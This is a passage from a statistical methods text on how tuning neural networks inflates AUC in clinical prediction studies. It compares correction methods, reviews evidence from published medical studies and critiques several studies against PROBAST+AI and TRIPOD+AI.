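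On four gene-expression datasets with 38 to 102 patients, the corrected error rates were mostly within 1.5 percentage points of nested cross-validation. The correction did less well when Bernau and colleagues replaced the outcomes with random labels, which made the true error rate 50%. On the colon cancer data, the lowest error rate among seven methods averaged 44.0%. The correction raised it only to 46.2%, while nested cross-validation gave 49.2%. In eight such tests, the correction removed only a third to a half of the optimism.

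This is probably because the weights depend on the same scores they are meant to correct. A configuration that did well by chance gets a high probability of winning, and so a large weight. If all configurations are equally good, the normal model predicts that about 71% of the optimism remains. BBC-CV also uses the observed scores to pick winners, but it avoids this problem by scoring each winner on patients not used to pick it.

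*Correcting the Optimal Resampling‐Based Error Rate by Estimating the Error Rate* (Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix, 2013) is the published version of the method. Tsamardinos and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues later found that a variant of it gave optimistic estimates in samples of up to 40 and pessimistic ones in larger samples. Tsamardinos and colleagues also point out that the normal model has to be adapted for each performance measure, so a team using AUC can't apply the formulas for error rates unchanged.

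### Bootstrap optimism correction

Clinical researchers often use a different bootstrap method, which starts from the apparent AUC, the AUC on the patients used for training. They draw a resample of patients, develop a new model on it, and measure how much better that model does on the resample than on the original patients:

corrected AUC = apparent AUC − average of (AUC on the resample − AUC on the original patients)

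Collins and colleagues specify that each resample must go through all the same modelling and selection steps as the original data, so a network grid has to be searched in full every time. In the example, 200 resamples add 200 × 126 = 25,200 training runs, which take seven hours at one second each. The investigators also have to keep all copies of a patient in the same fold, or the search will favour large networks that memorise patients.

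If investigators retrain only the winning size in each resample, they treat that size as if it were fixed in advance. The corrected estimate then accounts for overfitting of the weights but not for the choice among 25 networks. *A predictive model based on maternal immune-inflammatory markers for ARDS identification*, for example, reports refitting a random forest 500 times with the same six predictors and settings, without repeating the predictor screening or the choice of algorithm.

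Even with the full search, the method can fail for flexible networks, because a resample contains about 63% of the original patients. Suppose the predictors are useless, so a network's true AUC is 0.5, but the network memorises its training patients. It gives probabilities near 1 to those with events, near 0 to those without, and in between to everyone else. Its AUC on the resample is 1. In the original data, it has memorised at least one patient in 86% of the pairs of one patient with an event and one without, and it orders those pairs correctly. It orders half of the other 14% correctly by chance, for an AUC of 0.93. The estimated optimism is therefore only 0.07, and subtracting it from the apparent AUC of 1 gives a corrected AUC of 0.93, although the network has learned nothing useful. If the true AUC were 0.75, the corrected AUC would be 0.97.

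This is an extreme case, and weight decay or early stopping would make it less severe. But *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a substantial error in practice. Coley and colleagues trained a random forest to predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using 9.6 million visits, of which 2,318 were followed by a suicide. The bootstrap-corrected AUC was 0.878, the cross-validated AUC was 0.832, and the AUC on later visits was 0.811. They did not repeat the tuning in each resample, so the bootstrap could not correct for selection. But selection probably explains little of the error, because they tried only 12 combinations of settings and the winner's cross-validated AUC was much closer to the AUC on later visits. They attribute the error to the overlap between the resamples and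 the original data, though they did not design the study to test this.

The method works much better for simple regressions. In simulations by Smith and colleagues, bootstrap correction and cross-validation had similar bias in nearly all cases with at least ten events per predictor. With five or fewer, the bootstrap tended to overestimate performance by more than cross-validation underestimated it. The running example has three events per predictor and far fewer events than weights.

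*Combining missing data imputation and internal validation in clinical risk prediction models* (2024) also attributes a slight remaining optimism to the overlap, and describes the .632 estimator as an alternative. The standard form of this estimator weights the apparent AUC by 0.368 and the AUC on patients left out of the resamples by 0.632 (the paper prints the weights the other way round). The memorising network with a true AUC of 0.5 would get 0.68, which is closer than 0.93 but still far too high. Using only the left-out patients removes the overlap completely, but the estimate is then somewhat too low because each network learns from only about 126 different patients.

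Two established methods for calculating confidence intervals after bootstrap correction reflect the uncertainty in a procedure's average performance, but readers usually want to know about the final model. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) show this mismatch in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* and propose alternatives that generally gave more accurate intervals for AUC in simulations. The faster alternative needs no second level of resampling, but its intervals could be too narrow when there were few events per predictor, as in the example.

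### Shuffling the outcomes

Investigators can also estimate how high the selected model's validation AUC would be if the predictors contained no information. They shuffle the outcomes among the patients, as Boulesteix and Strobl did, rerun the whole grid search, and record the highest validation AUC.

In the example, the excess formula gives an average winning AUC of 0.54 on shuffled outcomes if r = 0.8. Networks trained on noise may be less alike, which would lower r, and with r = 0.5 the average would be 0.56. About one shuffle in 20 would give a winning AUC above 0.61 or 0.62. A winning AUC of 0.79 on the real outcomes is therefore very unlikely without some signal, but 0.60 would be unconvincing.

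The p-value compares the real result with the shuffled ones:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a winning AUC at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles)

With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the check takes 99 × 125 = 12,375 training runs. If every shuffle goes through the full search, selection raises the real and shuffled AUCs alike, so the comparison is fair. Comparing the selected configuration's real AUC with shuffled AUCs from one fixed configuration would make the p-value too small.

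Steinert and colleagues combine shuffling with repeated nested cross-validation. They used 50 shuffles to save time but say that a good approximation needs at least 999. For their student data, the AUC was 0.74 with 50 students (p = 0.02) and 0.54 with 25 (p = 0.39). The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if there were no real relationship. They describe it as the probability that there is no real relationship, which is a common misreading.

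A small p-value doesn't show how well the network performs. A network with a true AUC of 0.60 can have a very small p-value in a large cohort and still be of little clinical use. Subtracting the excess on shuffled data, such as 0.04, from the real AUC usually removes too much, because all the networks are equally useless on shuffled data, while on real data some are better than others and luck has less influence on the choice. For the two networks with true AUCs of 0.75 and 0.72, the excess is 0.005 on the real data and 0.011 on shuffled data.

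### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods for the original grid of 25 networks with five folds. The training runs listed are additional to those of the ordinary search. Every corrected AUC is still uncertain because there are only 60 events.

| Method | Extra training runs | What it needs | Remaining bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested cross-validation | 630 per repetition | All patient data and the complete program | Slightly low | Depends on the split, so repetition helps |
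| BBC-CV | None | Every configuration's prediction for every patient | Slightly low | Lower than nested cross-validation, according to Tsamardinos and colleagues |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani | None | Every configuration's AUC in every fold | Usually low with five or more folds, unpredictable with very small ones | High, because it relies on single folds |
| Bernau and colleagues | None if the search used repeated random splits | Every configuration's score in every split | High when the configurations are about equally good | Low |
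| Bootstrap optimism correction with the full search | 25,200 for 200 resamples | All patient data and the complete program | High for networks that nearly memorise their training data | Low for regressions with few events |
| Shuffled-label check | 12,375 for 99 shuffles | All patient data and the complete program | Gives no corrected AUC | Gives no corrected AUC |

One run of nested cross-validation takes about ten minutes in the example, so the investigators have no reason to avoid it. If each network took an hour to train, the same run would take 26 days on one processor, and BBC-CV would be the best substitute. BBC-CV is also the best choice for a finished study that kept the predictions of all its configurations. If the study kept only a table of fold AUCs, the Tibshirani correction gives a rough figure. The investigators can divide that figure by √K − 1 if the networks seem about equally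 good and each fold has at least ten or so events.

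## What is known about the optimism in published medical studies

Controlled experiments show how large selection optimism can be, but they don't measure it in the clinical literature. The most direct way to measure it there is to analyse the same patients with and without nesting, or to compare the selected model's validation AUC with its AUC on held-out patients. Few teams have done this with medical data. Reviews of published papers show how many investigators took precautions, but not how inflated the other results are. Surveys that compare small studies with large ones can reveal inflated results in the small studies, but selection is only one of several possible causes.

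### The same patients with and without nesting

The largest clinical comparison found almost no optimism. In *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation*, Wilimitis and Walsh (2023) predicted which of 41,121 hospital visits would end in death, as 4,320 did. The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. They kept ten predictors, fitted a logistic regression, and chose the type and strength of its penalty by grid search. The AUC was 0.814 with nested cross-validation and 0.818 to 0.821 with several versions of ordinary cross-validation. When they predicted length of stay with a random forest, the average error was 2.39 days with nesting and 2.38 days without.

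In this dataset, the small difference in AUC may come from pessimism in the nested estimate rather than optimism in the ordinary one. To check which estimate was more accurate, Wilimitis and Walsh set aside 20% of the visits, cross-validated on the rest, and scored the final model on the held-out visits. Both kinds of cross-validation gave slightly lower AUCs than the held-out visits did, and the nested estimate was among the lowest, by 1% to 2%. When they repeated the experiment with ten random splits, nested cross-validation was again slightly more pessimistic.

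The excess formula also predicts very little optimism here. With 4,320 deaths, the SE of the AUC is only 0.004, so even 25 equally good networks with r = 0.8 would produce optimism below 0.004, and the settings of a single penalised regression should produce less. Wilimitis and Walsh attribute the result to the large sample and the small grid. They conclude that nesting wasn't worth the extra work for their data, but still encourage it when there are many predictors relative to the number of patients, or many algorithms and settings to compare. Their dataset has 72 times as many events as the running example, so the result is reassuring only for very large cohorts.

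In the 2026 radiomics study, by contrast, Demircioğlu found that simple k-fold cross-validation overestimated the test AUC by up to 0.128 (± 0.057). This was the worst result across all combinations of dataset and validation scheme, so it is probably partly due to chance, and a typical overestimate would be smaller. Repeating the simple cross-validation five times before choosing a configuration lowered the overestimate by 0.018 to 0.030, as we would expect if noisy scores caused part of it, but the overestimate was still large. Nested cross-validation had only a minor bias, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards.

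Becker, Neidert and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap without tuning anything, in *Nested Cross-Validation Reveals Performance Inflation in MRI Radiomics for Early Mortality Prediction*. They extracted 1,284 measurements from the brain scans of 60 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For predicting death within six months, the AUC was 0.888 with their standard analysis and 0.815 with nested cross-validation. For death within a year, it fell from 0.816 to 0.593.

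That fall of 0.22 comes mainly from leakage, as Becker and colleagues say themselves, because their standard analysis selected predictors using all 60 patients before making the folds. It does not measure the effect of tuning, since they fixed all the settings beforehand and only compared three classifiers. A model with only clinical predictors, which needed no such selection, had an AUC of 0.708 with the standard analysis and 0.705 with nesting. (The paper prints the same two figures for both outcomes, so one pair may be a mistake.) Becker and colleagues warn against applying the size of the gap to other studies, because their processing of the scans left many of the texture measurements almost meaningless, and leakage does the most damage when there are many useless predictors to select from.

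A gap can also appear because the nested estimate is too low. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* reports that nested cross-validation with a leave-one-out outer loop scored consistently below chance on simulated data with nothing to predict. Geroldinger and colleagues found the same bias without nesting. In real data on patients' response to cancer immunotherapy, the AUC was 0.819 or 0.815 with an ordinary leave-one-out outer loop, and 0.835 or 0.838 with a version that keeps the proportion of events in the training data constant. A comparison that relied on leave-one-out could therefore show an optimism of about 0.02 when there is none.

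Neural networks have received much less attention. One recent study, *Predicting early neurological deterioration in acute branch atheromatous disease without reperfusion therapy* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026), had about as many events as the running example. It followed 369 patients with a type of stroke, 66 of whom deteriorated within a week. The researchers compared seven kinds of model, including a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and ran nested cross-validation on all seven. The best model, XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.846 on a validation set of 109 patients and 0.866 with nested cross-validation.

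Here the nested AUC is higher than the validation AUC, whereas optimism would make it lower. Chance could easily explain this, because the validation set had only 19 events and its AUC has a standard error of about 0.06. The nested AUC may also be slightly too high, because Zeng and colleagues had first chosen their five predictors using 260 of the patients, including most of those in each outer fold. The effect is probably small, since the same five predictors came up in at least 95% of resamples of those 260 patients. The article gives a nested AUC only for XGBoost, so it doesn't show how much tuning inflated the network's result.

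No published comparison on clinical data appears to isolate the effect of choosing the network's size. A study that did so would vary only the numbers of layers and neurons in its search grid, and would run the search with and without an outer loop on the same patients. It would also need many cohorts, or many small samples from one large cohort, because the gap between the two results in any single small sample is partly due to chance.

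### How often investigators take precautions

Systematic reviewers often judge prediction models with PROBAST, a checklist for risk of bias. One item is whether the investigators accounted for overfitting and optimism. Three reviews report ratings on this item for machine learning models or for a mixture of machine learning and regression models. *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) covered all medical specialties. *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* (Dhiman, Ma and colleagues, 2022) covered cancer. *Risk of bias in machine learning and statistical models to predict height* (Lawrence, Bacila and colleagues, 2025) covered the growth of fetuses and children.

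| Review | Models | Published in | Accounted for optimism | Did not | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 152, one from each study | 2018–2019 | 76 (50%) | 59 (39%) | 17 (11%) |
| Dhiman and colleagues | 152, from 62 studies | 2019 | 52 (34%) | 84 (55%) | 16 (11%) |
| Lawrence and colleagues | 180, from 50 studies | 2022 | 27 (15%) | 114 (63%) | 39 (22%) |

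The falling percentages don't show that practice is getting worse, because the reviews cover different specialties and had different raters. Andaur Navarro and colleagues also excluded papers that used only regression, whereas more than half of the models in the growth review were regressions. They rated one model per study, while the other two reviews rated every eligible model, so a careless paper with six models counts six times in those two.

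These figures are also a poor guide to selection optimism. Andaur Navarro and colleagues report that the half that examined overfitting used a random split, bootstrapping or cross-validation. Investigators can do any of these without repeating the tuning, so a team that reported the winning configuration's cross-validated AUC might still have received a "yes". Some models that received a "no" also had no settings to tune. All three reviews used the original PROBAST, which its developers designed mainly for regression, rather than PROBAST+AI, the later version for AI.

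The reviews show that many studies are small enough for optimism to matter. In the cancer review, 28 of the 62 studies reported enough information to calculate the number of events per candidate predictor. The median among those 28 was 9.4, and a quarter of them had 1.7 or fewer. The running example has 3, which is low but not unusual.

Rowe, Katzourou and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for the life-time risk prediction of Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed 12 studies that predicted the disease from genetic data. Four used a method that needs no tuning. Of the other eight, only two reported tuning their models inside a nested loop, three tuned their models but didn't say whether they nested the tuning, and three didn't mention tuning. None of the 12 used neural networks. The larger psychiatric review described earlier found a similar proportion of adequately cross-validated models.

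Recent papers still differ widely in which steps they nest within cross-validation. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a clinical prediction model for postoperative atrial fibrillation*, studied 540 patients who had surgery for lung cancer, 107 of whom developed an irregular heartbeat. They tuned seven kinds of model, including a neural network, by cross-validation on 379 patients and compared them on the other 161. They say they didn't use fully nested cross-validation because their main aim was to compare models and turn the best one into a clinical tool.

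That reason doesn't hold, because a held-out test makes an outer loop unnecessary only when a single model is scored on it. Xu and colleagues compared all seven models on the test patients and chose logistic regression for its calibration, its simplicity and its test AUC of 0.855, the highest of the seven. The published accuracy, precision and sensitivity imply that 32 of the test patients had the outcome, which gives an SE of about 0.044. By the excess formula with r = 0.8, the highest of the seven AUCs would be at most about 0.03 too high on average.

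Yasheng, Yusufu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-based machine learning application for interpretable prediction of prolonged length of stay*, studied 540 patients who had spinal surgery. They did use a nested search for tuning, because tuning and evaluating a model on the same data could bias the result. However, like the team in the stroke study, they selected their predictors before the nested search began.

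*A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, a study of cardiovascular risk, went further. It fixed its networks' architectures in advance, so it had no size to select. It tuned the remaining settings by nested cross-validation with five outer folds, repeated five times with new folds. It also used only patients from the outer training set to decide when to stop training, which avoided the early-stopping mistake described earlier.

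### Why small studies report better results

There has been evidence for years that small medical studies report inflated results. Vabalas and colleagues surveyed 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Half had 80 participants or fewer. The correlation between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy was −0.70, so smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation was −0.64 in the 41 brain imaging studies and −0.90 in nine studies with various other kinds of data. It was similar in five studies of movement, but that was too few to rule out chance.

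Vabalas and colleagues also describe two earlier surveys of brain imaging studies. Arbabshirani and colleagues found that smaller studies reported higher accuracy for several conditions, including schizophrenia, depression and Alzheimer's disease, but didn't measure the strength of the relationship. The median study in their survey had 88 participants. Varoquaux pooled studies from several review papers and found the same pattern.

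Without bias, we would expect larger studies to report higher accuracy, because models usually improve with more training data. In simulations with informative predictors, Vabalas and colleagues found that accuracy under nested cross-validation rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 samples. When they selected predictors and tuned the model on all the samples first, accuracy no longer followed this curve, and small samples often gave a perfect score. Whatever inflated the results of the small autism studies must have been strong enough to outweigh the disadvantage of having less data.

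The correlation of −0.70 measures how closely the studies follow the trend, not how many percentage points accuracy falls as studies grow, so it doesn't show how large the inflation was. Vabalas and colleagues point out that sample size accounts for 49% of the variance in reported accuracy, but this doesn't mean that half of the reported accuracy is bias.

#### Noise and publication bias

Sampling noise alone can't produce the trend. It makes the accuracies reported by small studies vary more, but they should be too low as often as they are too high. A bias appears only if selection favours the lucky results. This happens within a study when a grid search picks the highest score, and between studies when researchers and journals leave disappointing results unpublished.

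A calculation shows how similar the two effects can look. Suppose every model has a true accuracy of 70%, whatever the size of the study. In the first case, each team tests a single model and publishes only if its measured accuracy is above 70%. In the second, each team reports the best of 25 equally good configurations with r = 0.8, and always publishes.

| What happens | Average reported accuracy, 80 participants | Average reported accuracy, 800 participants |
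|---|---|---|
| One model per study, all results published | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| One model per study, only results above 70% published | 74.1% | 71.3% |
| Best of 25 configurations, all results published | 74.5% | 71.4% |

Publication bias makes the average 2.8 points lower in the large studies than in the small ones, and selection within each study makes it 3.1 points lower. A survey of published accuracies could not separate the two effects. They probably both occur and add up at least in part.

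#### Leakage and the choice of patients

Leakage probably contributes more than tuning to the optimism in this literature. According to Vabalas and colleagues, Arbabshirani and colleagues noted that most of the imaging studies had selected their predictors outside the cross-validation loop. In the simulations described earlier, that mistake inflated accuracy more than tuning did. It also inflates accuracy more in small samples, so it would produce the same trend.

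Small studies may also have patients who are easier to classify. A team that recruits 40 patients at one hospital can choose people with a clear diagnosis, compare them with healthy volunteers, and use the same scanner for everyone. A study of 1,000 people usually has to combine several hospitals and accept more doubtful cases. Rowe and colleagues' review, for example, included only models that distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from controls. It left out people with mild cognitive impairment because clinicians have long found the two conditions hard to tell apart. A model tested without these borderline patients can have a high AUC that is correct for the people in the study but would be lower in an ordinary memory clinic. Nested cross-validation wouldn't reveal this, because the AUC is unbiased for the kind of patients in the study.

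#### AUCs just above round numbers

The distribution of published AUCs is also evidence of optimism. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, collected 306,888 AUCs from PubMed abstracts. They found too many just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and too few just below, whereas the counts should change smoothly if nobody cared about particular values. Researchers often use these values as the boundaries for calling a model "good" or "excellent".

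The jumps at round numbers suggest decisions by people who know the thresholds. A team may keep trying new versions until the AUC passes 0.80, or it may put the AUC in the abstract only if it is high enough. Journals may also be more likely to accept a paper with an AUC of 0.81 than one with 0.79. An automatic grid search would not create these jumps, because it picks the highest AUC whether that is 0.79 or 0.81 and so shifts the whole distribution upwards.

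Repeated reanalysis is a form of selection, but it rarely leaves a record. White and colleagues' results suggest that some published AUCs are inflated in this way, but they don't show which ones or by how much. An AUC of 0.81 contributes equally to the jump at 0.80 whether it should have been 0.79 or 0.70.

### How much of the inflation could come from tuning

In the direct comparisons, inflation from selecting among configurations ranged from no measurable amount in 41,121 hospital visits to about 0.13 in the worst radiomics result. The gap of 0.05 to 0.06 estimated earlier for the running example, from experiments on non-medical data, lies within this range. The range excludes Becker and colleagues' gap of 0.22 because leakage caused most or all of it.

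The trend across small and large studies doesn't narrow the range. Tuning could account for a few percentage points of accuracy in a study of 80 people, but publication bias could account for about as much and leakage for considerably more. We can't separate these causes using the autism survey, because Vabalas and colleagues broke the correlation down by year and type of data but not by validation method. If leakage and tuning caused the trend, it should largely disappear among studies that nested every step. If it were just as strong in those studies, publication bias or the choice of patients would be more likely causes.

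## Checking a published study: a worked example

A reader with only the published article can often tell whether selection inflated the reported AUC, and roughly by how much. Five questions cover most cases:

1. How many configurations did the investigators try? Count every network size and multiply by the number of values for each other setting they tuned. If the article highlights the best of several kinds of model, count those too.
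2. On which patients did they score the configurations?
3. Does the reported AUC come from those same patients? If it comes from other patients, and the investigators scored only one model on them, selection has not inflated it.
4. How many events did the patients behind the reported AUC include?
5. If the AUC comes from cross-validation, did the investigators repeat the whole search in every outer fold? If they did, the number of configurations no longer matters for bias.

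If the study calculated its AUC on the same patients it used to choose the network's size, and had no outer loop, the answers to questions 1 and 4 go into the excess formula.

The second question can be hard to answer. Nistal-Nuño (2023), in *Outcome prediction for critical care patients with respiratory neoplasms*, trained a neural network on 80% of 1,221 intensive care stays and reported an AUC of 0.885 on the other 245. A software loop varied the number of hidden neurons, the learning rate and other settings to maximise the AUC, but Nistal-Nuño doesn't say which stays the loop used to calculate it. The search could have inflated the 0.885 only if the loop used the 245 test stays. If it did, and it tried 100 equally good combinations, the excess would be about 0.03 at r = 0.8.

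### A network for surgical intensive care

Yun, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Mortality in Surgical Intensive Care Unit Patients*, used 43 predictors to estimate which patients would die after major abdominal surgery. Of the 1,352 patients in their cohort, 120 died. The study is a good example because they openly describe their search for a network size.

They first tried a single hidden layer of 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 or 300 neurons. The AUC stopped rising at about 200, so they kept 200 neurons per layer and tried one to five layers. The network with one layer had the highest AUC. It was in both stages, so they compared ten networks in total. The network they chose has 9,001 weights, or 75 for each death.

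Yun and colleagues scored these networks by 10-fold cross-validation. Their reported AUC of 0.80 for the neural network also comes from 10-fold cross-validation of the same cohort, and they describe no outer loop, so it is a validation AUC or close to one.

The number of deaths behind it is less clear. Yun and colleagues say they used 70% of the data for training, 15% to decide when to stop training, and 15% for a completely independent test. They then describe 10-fold cross-validation as randomly shuffling these three sets. Ten random shuffles would leave about 20% of patients out of every test set, whereas ordinary 10-fold cross-validation tests each patient once. They also don't make clear whether any test patients were kept out of the size search.

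A 15% test set has about 203 patients and 18 deaths. For an AUC of 0.80, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.064, so the 95% interval would run from 0.67 to 0.93. If all 120 deaths contributed to the estimate, the standard error would be 0.025.

The table shows the excess for ten equally good networks under four readings of the methods. The rows for ten random test parts use the large-sample results of Nagler and colleagues.

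| How Yun and colleagues may have scored the networks | SE | Excess, r = 0.9 | Excess, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 10-fold cross-validation | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Ten random 15% test parts, the same for every network | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Ten random 15% test parts, drawn again for every network | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| One 15% test part | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.044 |

The optimism is therefore plausibly 0.01 to 0.04, which would put the network's true AUC at about 0.76 to 0.79. Real differences between the ten networks would lower the optimism, and the extra noise of cross-validation would raise it. Training on only 70% of the patients would also make the AUC slightly too low.

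Even in the best case, with all 120 deaths, the AUC is uncertain by about ±0.05 due to chance, which is more than the likely optimism. Nobody can recover the true AUC from the article. BBC-CV could correct for choosing among the ten networks, but it requires every network's predictions for every patient, and the patient data are available only with the hospital review board's permission.

### Numbers that don't agree

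The estimate above assumes that the 0.80 is otherwise sound, but several other figures in the article cast doubt on that. The most obvious is the AUC of the decision tree that Yun and colleagues compared with the network. They report it as 0.96 in the abstract and discussion, but as 0.75 in the results section, which is below the network's 0.80. The discrepancy matters because they conclude by recommending the decision tree in particular. The 0.96 may be the tree's AUC on the patients it was trained on, but they don't explain it.

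The reported network size is also inconsistent. One passage describes a layer of 100 neurons, and the next gives 200 as the result of the search, so it isn't certain which network produced the 0.80. The abstract lists 1,384 patients instead of 1,352.

The network's precision and recall don't fit the cohort either. Yun and colleagues report a recall of 0.95 (the share of deaths that the network identified) and a precision of 0.74 (the share of its predicted deaths that were real). At those values, the network would have identified 114 of the 120 deaths in the full cohort with only about 40 false alarms among the 1,232 survivors, and its AUC would have been at least 0.92. The values also don't fit if survival was the predicted outcome, because the network would then have predicted survival for more patients than the cohort contains.

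The decision tree has a similar problem. Its lowest error rate was 25%, but predicting survival for everyone would have been wrong for only 9% of patients.

These figures would make sense if about half the patients in the analysis had died. Yun and colleagues may have balanced the numbers of survivors and deaths, although they don't mention it. Discarding survivors until the groups were equal would have little effect on the AUC and would raise its standard error only from 0.025 to 0.029. But if they instead duplicated the records of patients who died before splitting the data, the leakage described earlier could inflate the AUC far more than choosing among ten networks would.

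Finally, the AUCs vary too little. Yun and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0017 across ten validation runs of the network. It should be about 0.06 for a test set with 18 deaths, and about 0.08 for a tenth of the cohort, with 12 deaths. Perhaps they scored the whole cohort in each run, so the AUCs differed only because the patients were split differently.

The study used these small standard deviations in a t-test, which showed that the network was significantly better than the tree (p < 0.00001). A second test in the same article showed no significant difference. The t-test treats ten analyses of the same patients as independent evidence, so it shows that the result is repeatable in this cohort, not that it would hold in new patients.

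### Two studies from 2026

In *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals key surgical parameters*, Klein, Heuser and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller cohort but a better design. They predicted twelve outcomes in 326 men who had their prostate removed, using information collected before surgery. For each outcome, they tuned a neural network and three other kinds of model by nested cross-validation, with five outer and five inner folds. They also put a penalised regression through the same procedure, which makes the comparison with a simpler model fair.

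A reader can rule out inflation from tuning without knowing how many networks Klein and colleagues tried. A smaller concern is that they describe filling in missing values and discarding some predictors as steps before training, so both steps may have used patients from the outer folds. They discarded predictors because of missing data or overlap with other predictors, not because of their relation to the outcome, so any bias is probably small. Their code is public, so a reader can check the order of the steps.

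The other concern is that picking the best of four models by their AUCs on the outer folds is again a form of selection. One of the outcomes, a decision about examining tissue during surgery, split the patients roughly in half. If all four models had a true AUC of 0.70 for this outcome and r were 0.8, the highest nested AUC would be only about 0.01 too high. The twelve outcomes also give a reader twelve chances to notice an unusually good result.

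A study can also search over network size without nested cross-validation and still avoid inflating its AUC. In *Early prediction of longitudinal treatment adherence in obstructive sleep apnea*, Domínguez-Guerrero, Álvarez and colleagues (2026) predicted which of 2,180 patients using a breathing device at night would still be using it regularly after 3, 6 and 12 months. They used 60% of the patients for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and searched networks with one to three layers of 10 to 125 neurons. They didn't use the test patients to choose the size, so they didn't need an outer loop.

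They did compare three kinds of model on the 436 test patients. At three months the network had the highest AUC, 0.910, and the other two had 0.900 and 0.896. About 190 of the test patients had stopped regular use, so the standard error is only about 0.015, and picking the best of three inflates the AUC by less than 0.01. If the AUC estimates have a correlation of r = 0.8, the network's lead of 0.010 is about one standard deviation of the difference, which is weak evidence that the network is better.

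The size of the search is uncertain because the stated limit was 125 neurons, yet the network chosen for six months had layers of 150 and 80, and the one for 12 months had a single layer of 750. Domínguez-Guerrero and colleagues must have searched more widely than they report, or misreported the search's result. A wider search wouldn't inflate the test AUC unless they had extended it after seeing test results.

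The published AUCs may even be too low. If software receives yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, the AUC it calculates is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which usually understates how well a model ranks patients. The network's sensitivity of 87.7% and specificity of 94.2% at three months average to 0.91, the same as its AUC. Four of the nine published AUCs match this average after rounding, and three others are within 0.005 of it.

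### What PROBAST+AI and TRIPOD+AI ask

Two published checklists cover most of the five questions. TRIPOD+AI lists what investigators should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether the methods were sound.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items. It states that the list doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for appraising quality. The longer version, the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024), has the most useful details for checking a size search.

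*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) separates the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its evaluation, with 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation. This resembles the distinction between selection loss and selection optimism. *PROBAST+AI* also distinguishes bias from imprecision, so a wide confidence interval is not in itself a sign of bias.

| Reader's question | What TRIPOD+AI asks investigators to report | What PROBAST+AI asks about the evaluation |
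|---|---|---|
| How many configurations? | Which hyperparameters they tuned, and how (12c) | No direct question |
| Scored on which patients? | How they divided the data, and what they used each part for (12a) | Whether they avoided leakage between training and test data (4.5) |
| Is the reported AUC from those patients? | Which data gave each performance estimate (23a) | Whether they went beyond performance on the training data (4.1) |
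| How many events? | Participants and events in each analysis, including tuning (21) | Whether the sample size was reasonable (4.2) |
| Was the search repeated in every fold? | Whether they replayed every step of model building, including tuning, during internal validation (12c) | Whether they replicated all development steps in the resampling (4.6) |

Investigators can satisfy every TRIPOD+AI item in the table and still publish an inflated AUC. They could state that they tuned ten networks by cross-validation, did not repeat the tuning in an outer loop, and reported the best network's AUC. Readers could then estimate how much that AUC is inflated. Item 12c would be more useful for this if it explicitly required studies to report the number of configurations.

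PROBAST+AI question 4.6 addresses the fault directly. Reviewers answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no", or with "no information", and then rate the whole analysis as having a low, high or unclear risk of bias. Moons and colleagues say that a single "no" doesn't automatically mean a high risk, which is sensible because failing to nest a small search matters little with 4,000 events but a great deal with 60. However, the questions give no threshold for acceptable inflation.

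Reviewers use this freedom differently. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a systematic review, rated a domain as high risk if the answer to any of its questions was "no" or "probably no". *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* (Yimer, Belsti and colleagues, 2026) found a generally low risk of bias in 20 models. Yet only 13 of the models had internal validation, only one study justified its sample size appropriately, and the smallest number of events was 10. A "low risk" rating therefore does not by itself show that an AUC is free of selection optimism.

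Missing information causes another disagreement. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the original PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed didn't report tuning or safeguards against leakage. The reviewers expected a full assessment with the AI version to mostly measure poor reporting rather than demonstrated bias. But a reader deciding whether to trust an AUC can't assume an unreported step was done correctly.

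Yun and colleagues published before either checklist existed, so it would be unfair to criticise them for not following TRIPOD+AI, but PROBAST+AI can still be used to judge the result. The answer to question 4.1 is "yes", because they used cross-validation, and the answer to 4.6 is "probably no". The description of the split gives too little information to answer 4.5. A high-risk rating for the analysis seems right, though more because of the contradictory figures than because of a search over ten networks.

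Another concern, unrelated to selection, is whether the predictors would be available when doctors use the model (PROBAST+AI question 2.4). Two of the most important predictors in the decision tree were the peak dose of dopamine and the number of days of intravenous feeding, which doctors can't know when a patient arrives in intensive care. If the model is meant for use on arrival, even a correctly nested AUC would be too high.

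### A methods paragraph for the running example

The investigators in the running example can answer all five questions in one paragraph. This version uses the revised grid, with invented values for weight decay and number of epochs. Square brackets mark details that depend on the study.

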